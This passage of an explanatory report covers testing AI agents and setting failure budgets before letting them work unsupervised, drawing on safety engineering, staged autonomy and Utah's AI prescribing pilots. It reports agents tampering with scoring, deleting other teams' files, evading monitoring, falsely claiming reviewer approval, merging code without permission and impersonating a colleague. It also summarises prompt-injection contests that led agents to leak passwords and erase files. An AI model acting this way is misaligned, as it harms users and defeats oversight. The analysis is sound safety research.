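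Self-driving cars brought the argument to a wider public. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles of test driving would demonstrate that they are safe. Americans have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles driven. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), matching that rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles. The zero-failure calculation gives 300 million for a rate of exactly one per 100 million, and slightly less for the actual rate, which is a little higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover 275 million miles.

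Agents are easier to test than aircraft because testers can run thousands of copies cheaply and faster than real time. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, checking even their very low failure rate takes 16 days. They set this case aside because flight software receives ten inputs a second, but an office agent is closer to the slow system. At 50 cents a run, the 30,000 runs that can show a severe-failure rate below 0.01% would cost $15,000, which many companies could afford. Three billion runs would cost $1.5 billion.

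Running an agent many times still leaves doubts about the test itself. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after 20 years and observed that faster computers had made very long tests possible. Doubt had shifted to whether the test environment and the program that marks the results could be trusted. If an agent's grader misses half of all severe failures, for example, no number of runs will correct the measured rate. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a numerical limit on what testing can show, though others often cite them for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can gather.

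### Using more than clean runs

Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior evidence can be used to answer this argument, but they calculate that it adds little. For example, a previous version of the agent may have worked for a year without harm, and the same careful developer may have built both versions. If the last n products of a development method all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful versions, the chance is 11/12, or about 92%, which is too low for anyone worried about a one in 10,000 failure. The calculation also depends on the new version resembling the old ones, and a new language model may not.

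Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Developers who could do so but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the sceptics' argument, which is about extremely low failure rates and still allows useful estimates of moderate ones.

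Another approach is to make the agent's reliability matter less. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear regulators assumed safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 times it was needed, however good the evidence of its reliability, so plants had to have separate safeguards. The equivalent for a refund agent is a payment system that rejects any refund above $500 and stops issuing refunds after a daily total. These limits take a few lines of code, which someone can check completely, and they hold whatever the agent does.

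A second AI model that reviews the agent's actions is a weaker safeguard. If the agent fails severely once in 1,000 runs and the reviewer misses one dangerous action in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one uncaught failure in a million runs. Littlewood and Strigini reject this kind of calculation even for programs written by separate teams, because such programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The AI judges that Iyengar tested also tended to fail on the same inputs.

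### Testing where the danger is

Littlewood and Strigini think stress tests are good for finding software faults but poor for estimating reliability. Engineers trust a bridge with ordinary traffic once it has held more weight in a test than it will carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs and may have no quantity like weight to increase.

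Concentrating tests on dangerous tasks helps to estimate a failure rate when the owner knows how common those tasks are. Suppose an agent can delete records in only 1% of its tasks, because the software withholds permission in the rest. If it makes 2,995 runs on tasks where it can delete records, without a wrongful deletion, its rate of wrongful deletion is below 0.1% on those tasks and below 0.001% across all tasks. Establishing the overall bound with randomly drawn tasks would have taken about 300,000 runs. This shortcut depends on the permissions working and the 1% figure being right, and the result covers only deletions.

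Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to do something similar inside the model. They adjust the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from this unsafe version and weight each one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would usually see no harmful ones.

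The results matched estimates from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many answers. They also showed that a single attempt can miss most of the requests a model will eventually answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests in one attempt. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

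The method requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so customers of a closed model cannot use it. Angell and colleagues tested it on small models that gave a single answer without reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to conversations, but extending it to an agent that acts over hundreds of steps would be much harder, because the importance weights for each step multiply and can become extremely uneven.

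### Forecasting from the worst cases observed

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. For each request in the test, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the behaviour they are worried about. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one tends to grow in a regular way as the test includes more requests. They take the ten highest probabilities, convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to estimate the highest probability among many more requests.

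Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous request in a typical 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous in a typical 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. This would warn an owner who had not yet seen a failure.

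Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of requests, mostly attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings of this test, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest ten. They also forecast whether a model with different instructions would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, again with smaller errors than the simpler method.

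A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate, but an owner with a limit of one in 8,000 needs to know whether the agent is within it. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained. They also relied on later requests being of the same kind as the earlier ones, so the old trend line may no longer apply if a company gives its agent a new tool. The experiments used single answers. With an agent, estimating a probability for each task would take hundreds of full runs.

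Each of these methods uses an assumption in place of additional test runs. The owner has to believe that permissions work, that a judge recognises harm, or that a trend continues beyond the observed data. Permissions are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start by restricting what the agent can do, then use statistics for the harm that remains possible.

### What current agents do

The broadest recent comparison of misconduct by agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each agent attempting every variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose,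 and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheats in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. Among 20 models, the average ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

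Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, and they are a good reason to avoid using the worst models for unsupervised work. The low figures are less informative. Because the runs repeat the same scenarios, the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to the number of runs. An agent that never cheated in any run could still always cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios. The figures also combine acts of very different severity, since deleting a colleague's files does lasting damage and fooling a test's scoring program may do none. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that minor cheating predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. That is plausible, but a cheating rate can't be converted into a rate of severe failure without evidence of how often one leads to the other.

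Records of real work avoid the problem of invented scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. A team that runs 100 sessions a day would see about two severe cases of each behavior per day at those rates. Sampling error is small with 8,600 sessions, but the rates depend on what the researchers counted as severe.

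Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which 622 involve destructive actions. A language model rated 121 of the reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These counts do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well and people seldom post about those runs. The reports are more useful for adding to the list of possible failures before a test.

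### Attackers who can try again

The failures discussed so far are accidents or unprovoked misconduct. An attacker looks for the agent's rare failures and can try repeatedly. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This is best-of-k success, but it benefits the attacker. The agent's average resistance to attack is therefore little help in estimating the defender's risk unless the number of tries is known.

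A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that attackers eventually broke all 50 agents in the company's contests, although only about one chat in 25 led to a violation. The violations included posting passwords on social media and erasing a user's files.

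In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8% of them. The success rate against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was 0.3%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success against that model would be 26% over 100 attempts and 95% over 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, nearly anyone who sent that many would have succeeded, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but skill probably explains much of the gap. A skilled attacker may therefore succeed far sooner than the average suggests, even if an unskilled one fails 1,000 times. Attackers can also share what works. Zou found that 15 to 50% of successful attacks on one model also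 worked on others.

A defender can limit an attacker's tries by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, but this does little against someone who can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the same model. Restricting the agent's permissions is again more dependable. If an agent that reads email from strangers cannot send money or export customer records, an attacker who succeeds on the hundredth try gains much less.

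## Setting failure targets and granting autonomy in stages

Other industries have long had to decide how far to trust a machine that runs unsupervised. Each of their best-known limits applies to one function or one severity of harm, and none applies to the machine's overall accuracy.

### Targets in safety engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the following bands for the probability that the system fails when needed. The last column adds the number of failure-free trials that would show, at 95% confidence, that this probability is below the band's upper limit.

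| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure each time the system has to act | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | From 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A system that fails once in every 20,000 times it has to act qualifies for SIL 4. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement as less than 1 in 100,000, but that is the bottom of the band. For systems that have to act more than once a year, the standard limits failures per hour instead.

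A level applies to a single safety function. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates what the function must do from how likely it must be to do it. For the boiler, the first requirement might be to cut off the fuel above a certain pressure, and the second might be to fail to do so less than once in every 100 times it is needed. Neither requirement depends on how well the boiler heats water.

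The required level depends on the risk the owner will accept. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* explains that the calculation uses the tolerable rate of accidents and the rate at which the safety system has to act. Suppose the pressure gets too high once every two years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 1,000 years. The cut-off will have to act 500 times in that time and may fail once, so it needs SIL 2. If the pressure got too high only once in 20 years, the cut-off could fail once in 50 times and would need only SIL 1. Some industries set the level without numbers. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) also includes qualitative methods, and the choice of method depends on the sector and the circumstances.

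Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours applies only to catastrophic failures. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one per ten million hours for hazardous failures and one per 100,000 hours for major ones. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for reactor computers and models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. British regulators also required safeguards separate from the safety software.

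An owner can set limits for an agent in the same way. With a $5 review that catches 80% of failures, the break-even rule allows an average loss of $6.25 per task without review, or $62,500 on 10,000 tasks. The owner of the refund agent might divide that sum among the four failures on the earlier list:

| Failure | Cost of each | Number allowed in 10,000 tasks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund that is due | $20 | 500 | $10,000 |
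| Pays a large refund to the wrong person | $500 | 40 | $20,000 |
| Sends one customer's details to another | $5,000 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Refunds every order from the past week | $50,000 | 0.25 | $12,500 |

An agent could stay within all four limits while succeeding on only 94.6% of tasks. Another could succeed on 99% and still be too dangerous if 20 of its 100 failures leaked customer details, which would cost $100,000. The four limits have to share one total for losses, because if the owner set each one at its own break-even rate and the agent reached all four, the losses would be four times what the rule allows. The rule sets only maximums, and the owner can lower any row, since four leaks a month may be illegal, or wrong whatever the savings.

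### What carries over to agents

IEC 61508 assigns the safety integrity level to the fuel cut-off rather than the boiler. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the cut-off is a surrounding safeguard, such as a payment system that blocks mass refunds. Suppose the agent attempts a mass refund once a month, and the owner will accept one getting through every ten years. The block can then fail once in 120 attempts. Meeting that target with a few lines of ordinary software is much easier than making the agent 120 times more reliable.

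The agent itself is harder to fit into this scheme. A fuel cut-off has one input, pressure, and engineers know the range it must handle. A customer can ask an agent for anything, in any words, so it is often unclear whether a new request falls within the range the tests covered. The owner can restrict the agent to certain request types and tools, but something still has to recognize which requests are of those types.

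A cut-off also stays the same until an engineer replaces it, while the company behind a hosted model can change the model without renaming it. An owner can check for such changes by regularly giving the agent tasks with known results. Suppose the agent normally fails 5% of them, and the owner investigates whenever it fails ten or more out of 100. The owner would then detect a rise in the failure rate to 15% about 94% of the time, with a false alarm in about 3% of checks. The owner would not detect a rise in the severe-failure rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, because 100 tasks would usually contain no severe failure at either rate.

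Duplication is another difference. Engineers often install two or three copies of a part so that one can fail safely, and they know that the copies may fail together. IEC (2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of such common causes in hardware. A simple version assumes that a share β of each unit's failures also affects its duplicates. If each unit fails with probability q, the chance that both of two units fail is about

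β × q + ((1 − β) × q)².

With q at 1% and independent failures, both units fail together once in 10,000 times. If β is 10%, they fail together about once in 925 times. Adding a third unit improves this only to about once in 1,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

For copies of one model, β is probably far above 10%. In the ComponentBench test, an agent built on GPT-5 mini failed about 132 of 278 tasks in each of two passes. About 108 of those tasks (82%) failed both times, compared with about 63 if the failures had been independent. A second copy would therefore have corrected only 18% of the first one's failures, even with a perfect checker to choose between them. An owner can measure this overlap for any agent by running each task twice.

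### Error budgets

Companies that run websites limit failures with an error budget. A service with a target of 99.9% uptime may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers may release new features until that time is used up, and then they stop releases and work on reliability.

For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month, a 99.9% target allows ten failures. If an eleventh occurs, a person goes back to reviewing every output before it takes effect. This is better than a single test because the agent's autonomy depends on its continued reliability, and everyone knows beforehand what will end it.

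An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% would exceed this budget in about 42% of months by chance. One with half that rate would exceed it in about 1% of months, and one with twice the rate in 99%. An agent's failure rate should therefore be well below the target before anyone relies on it, or staff will keep switching review on and off. Three failures in a day are worth investigating at once, without waiting for the month to end, because at the target rate that should happen only about once in 200 days.

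The owner can count a failure against the budget only if somebody finds it. Suppose a person checks 500 of the month's 10,000 outputs and notices 80% of the failures among them. If the agent makes ten failures that month, the person will find 0.4 on average, and will find none in two months out of three. A sample of this size works for a budget of 100 failures but not for a budget of ten. For rare failures, the owner needs a check that covers every task, such as an automatic comparison of refunds with orders.

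Each severity class also needs its own failure budget, because ten leaks in a month are much worse than ten small mistakes. For the worst class, the budget is in practice zero, so review resumes after the first severe failure.

### A staged procedure

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot to real work. They leave the numbers to the organisation. The following example covers one type of task, refunds that cost the shop $500 when they go wrong. The agent handles 10,000 of these a month, and their break-even failure rate was 1.25%.

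| Stage | What happens to the agent's output | Evidence needed to move to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated test | It changes only a copy of the database | At most 8 failures in 300 different past requests |
| 2. Parallel running | Staff handle the same live requests, and only their decisions take effect | At most 8 failures in 300 live requests |
| 3. Full review | It takes effect after a person approves it | At most 5 failures found in 1,050 requests |
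| 4. Sample review | It takes effect at once, and a person checks 500 a month | At most 8 failures found in 1,500 checks over three months |
| 5. Unattended | It takes effect at once, and nobody checks it | |

An agent moves to the next stage when it has produced the evidence required to leave the current one. A severe failure at any stage stops its progress, however good its other results.

The first two stages show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a loose limit, but people still protect the customers at that point. Stage 3 has to show that the rate is below 1.25%. The reviewer catches only 80% of failures, so the rate of failures found has to be below 1%, and five in 1,050 is few enough to show that. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass stage 3 about three times in four, while one exactly at the limit would pass one time in 20. Stage 4 applies the same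 1% limit to the sample. The 80% catch rate is an estimate, so the owner should keep planting known failures to measure it.

Running the agent in parallel with staff shows whether live requests are harder than the old ones. Staff make mistakes too, so when they disagree with the agent, a second person should decide who was right without knowing which answer was the agent's. This stage suits paperwork better than conversation, because a customer can hold only one conversation at a time.

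None of these stages can rule out a very rare disaster. Even if a perfect reviewer saw no severe failure in 1,050 requests, that would show only that the rate is below 0.3%. The owner's limit for the $50,000 failure was 0.25 in 10,000 tasks, or 0.0025%. The owner should therefore use permissions to make the worst actions impossible before stage 4, when outputs start to take effect unchecked.

Many tasks should stay at stage 4 permanently. Checking one refund in 20 costs 25 cents per task, while an unnoticed rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 5% would cost the shop an extra $22.50 per task. Unattended work makes sense when even a large, unnoticed rise in failures would cost little, as with labeling product photos.

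The procedure also needs a demotion rule. In this example, a task type returns to stage 3 at once after a severe failure or if it exceeds its budget, and the agent has to pass that stage again on new requests. If the failure involved a tool that other task types use, those task types also go back. Demotion should require less evidence than promotion because a mistaken demotion costs only about $5,250 for 1,050 reviews, little more than the cost of ten wrong refunds.

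### Fresh evidence after a change

A record applies only to one combination of model, prompt and tools. Changing only the harness nearly halved Devstral-2's average. A new model may fail on different tasks, a reworded prompt may change how the agent reads a policy, and a new tool may make new kinds of harm possible. After a change of model or prompt, the safest rule is to repeat the first three stages for every task type. After a change to one tool, the owner can repeat them only for the task types that use that tool.

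Stage 3 takes just over three days at 10,000 requests a month but more than five months at 200 a month, by which time the owner may well want to change the model again. A small office may never collect enough evidence to leave full review, and accepting this is better than lowering the standard. Large customers can keep the old version working at its current stage while the new one runs in parallel, so an upgrade doesn't interrupt the service.

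The agent's surroundings also change. Rabanser and colleagues note that companies move databases, change the formats their software uses and update tool libraries. They recommend repeating tests over time to find out whether reliability has declined unnoticed. An owner who changed nothing should still repeat the isolated test at regular intervals, using recent requests.

### Handing over to a person

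An agent that could tell when it was likely to fail could do the easier tasks alone and leave the rest to a person. Rabanser and colleagues measure two properties this requires, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. The discrimination score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Assigning confidence at random would score about 0.5.

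Handover depends mainly on discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks and states 95% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to hand over one task and not another. Calibration has improved more consistently than discrimination in recent models, so an owner should test for both. Suppose an agent that fails 5% of the time discriminates fairly well:

| Tasks handed to a person | Failure rate on the tasks the agent keeps |
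|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The least confident 10% | 2% |
| The least confident 25% | 1% |

To get below 1.25%, the agent has to hand over 25% of its tasks, so at 10,000 tasks a month the owner needs enough people to handle 2,500. The owner should also choose the confidence cut-off on one set of tasks and confirm it on another, because the cut-off that looks best on the first set does so partly by luck. The same confidence figures may mean something different with a new model, so the owner has to choose the cut-off again after an upgrade.

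Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. For a refund, a rating at that point is too late to prevent a wrong payment, so the software has to hold the payment until it has the rating.

Agents often overlook signs that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice an error and recover, and a language model annotated the runs.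 But the results are a good reason not to make the agent's own doubts the only trigger for handover.

A program could also use fixed rules to call a person when an agent has made no progress for 20 turns, two records disagree, or a payment exceeds a limit. It should call a person after a crash too. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter ended the run, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A confidence score would not have helped in those runs because no agent was still running to give one.

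### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI in regulated work under temporary agreements. One took effect in October 2026, when Nolla Health's system began writing initial prescriptions for acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system serves adults whose acne is not severe and can prescribe only approved skin treatments.

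ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. In the first, covering 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, physicians review a sample every week.

If physicians found no failures among the first 100 patients, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3.0%. Finding no failures among 500 patients would lower the limit to 0.6%, or to 0.5% if the 500 were in addition to the first 100.

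A clean record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as a failure. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is 1.7%, and four disagreements in 100 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9%. But many disagreements may be harmless. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that in an earlier Utah pilot run by the company Doctronic, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and most of the disagreements carried mild risks. Physicians therefore need to grade each disagreement by the harm it could do.

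A failure rate of 3% may be tolerable when the failure is a cream that does not suit the patient, since the patient can stop using it. The bigger danger is that the system mistakes a serious condition for acne. If one patient in 1,000 has such a condition, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients include none, and a 61% chance that the first 500 include none. A better test would show the system many known cases of serious conditions. The restriction to mild treatments probably protects patients more than the length of the stages does.

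Reaching 100 patients is not supposed to end full review automatically. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and that it cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. The system must also hand a case to a person after certain events, including a worsening condition, a mismatch in the patient's identity and any safety concern. The office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases.

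The state can end a pilot at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also has an intermediate step. If the company breaks its obligations, the office may demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The company must report complaints and any harm to patients that it becomes aware of, but some harm will go unreported because a patient may simply go to another doctor. The state's powers also depend on officials deciding to use them. A company that copies the scheme could add a rule that one serious error restores full review the same day.

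The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla its own reason to be careful. It forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service, so Nolla bears some of the cost of failures it could have prevented.

The Doctronic pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why evidence should be specific to a type of task. Under the original terms, full review could end after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely used drug might have lost its review after one or two renewals. Utah changed the rule so that each group of medications needs its own 250, and the office must still approve ending full review. A record of 250 renewals without a failure puts the group's failure rate below 1.2%. After full review ends, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to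 Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Utah's medical board had recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answer is reasonable as long as physicians review every refill and catch most errors, but it no longer applies once the system works alone.

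### How many companies skip human review

In one set of surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat, some companies have become more cautious about automatic approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of respondents whose companies let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. These figures exclude companies that use no autonomous agents. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

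A drop of 19 points in a month is suspiciously large. The two surveys sampled different people, all VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that use autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, though the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The surveys are fair evidence that many companies hesitate to remove human approval, but weak evidence of how quickly opinion changed across the economy.

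The 56% also includes companies that did not yet allow unreviewed changes. In August, 32% of the companies with autonomous agents allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were still preparing to allow them.

Of the respondents whose companies test AI before releasing it, 61% reported at least one case in the past year of an agent or other AI feature passing the tests and then failing in front of customers. This is not a failure rate, because a company with 50 agents has many more chances to see such a case than a company with one. But it suggests that an agent that passes an internal test should work under human review for a period before it works alone.

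## Whether published results overstate readiness

Most organisations will see other people's test results before they run their own tests. In an experiment described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But they completed 0% of the tasks acceptably, since Epoch would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. A reader who saw only the 65% figure might think the models were two-thirds of the way to working alone.

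### Seven questions to ask about a score

1. Which statistic is it? A percentage may be best-of-k, average or all-of-k success, or the share of requirements met, like Epoch's 65%.
2. How many tasks and runs did the tester use? A score of 80% on 50 unrelated tasks with one run each has a standard error of 5.7 points.
3. What does the margin of error cover? A margin for repeat runs on the same tasks is too narrow for a decision about future work.
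4. Who chose among the attempts? If the grader's own tests picked the winner, users will not get the published success rate unless they have an equally good checker.
5. Which tools, retries and effort settings did the agent have? A score at maximum effort may not apply to an agent that runs at medium effort to save money.
6. How did the grader treat failures? It may count refusals and crashes as zero, leave them out, or let another model finish the task. A pass-or-fail grader also ignores how much harm a failure did.
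7. How closely do the tasks match the intended work, including the way people phrase their requests?

If a published result leaves one of these questions open, it is safest to assume the less favourable answer.

A published score can depend on a model's safeguards as well as its ability. On Terminal-Bench, R&D World (2026) lists 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card (the technical report released with a new model), these are averages over five runs at maximum effort, not best attempts. But in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a safety refusal caused a switch partway through to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the other runs went equally well for both models, the switch lowered scores in the affected runs by about 18 points on average. Both scores are correct.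 A Fable 5 customer would have got 84.3% on those tasks, but 88.0% is closer to what the underlying model can do.

The same table lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, 0.9 points below Fable 5. That figure comes from OpenAI's launch materials, and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Moving GPT-5.4 out of Codex lowered its SWE Atlas score by 5.5 points, so a 0.9-point gap between agents in different harnesses is no evidence that one model is better.

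The effect of the safeguards also depends on the mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a leaderboard, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported switches in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so any ProgramBench score for Fable 5 with switching enabled measured Opus 4.8 as well.

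### What the latest results report

The same issue could arise with the newest Claude models, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Several organisations have tested Fable 5.2, its main rivals GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, or the version before it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) are leaderboard entries covering many benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares all three developers' models on professional tasks. Epoch has repeated its office test and reports the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench-Science, which requires an agent to plan, run and check a scientific investigation.

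| Source and models | Published result | Conditions | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vellum, from Anthropic: Fable 5.1 | Average of 52.6%, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points | Anthropic's own set-up | Whether the same investigations fail every time |
| Artificial Analysis: Fable 5.2 | 65 on an index of many benchmarks | Maximum effort, with a switch to another model after refusals | The success rate on any one kind of work |
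| Vals AI: Fable 5.1 | One score per benchmark, most with a margin | Maximum effort, up to 128,000 tokens of output | How much harm the failures would do |
| Kan and colleagues: GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra first overall | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Precise scores for single fields |
| Hong: Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others | No model met the standard for employees | Real tasks from Epoch | How the models would do in another office |
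| Gray Swan: GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Cheating in 0.8% and 8.0% of runs | 25 scenarios | How often cheating leads to severe harm |

None of these headline figures is an all-of-k success rate, and only Gray Swan's measures misconduct. Developers tend to put evidence about harm in their system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's latest system card, which has sections on prompt injection, impossible tasks and escapes from test environments. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should read those sections before the benchmark table.

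The system card also describes a 16-hour biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. The participants' answers are good evidence that the model saves experts time, but not that it should work without them.

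Published margins of error can also understate uncertainty. Vals AI lists one result for Fable 5.1 as 100.00% with a margin of 0.00. If that test had 50 tasks, a perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% on similar tasks. Another result is 63.33%, also with a margin of 0.00, which almost certainly leaves out the luck of which tasks the test contained. The main issue with Kan and colleagues' benchmark is the limited number of tasks. If its 206 tasks are spread evenly across fields, each field has about 19, and a pass-or-fail score near 50% in one field would have a standard error of more than 11 points.

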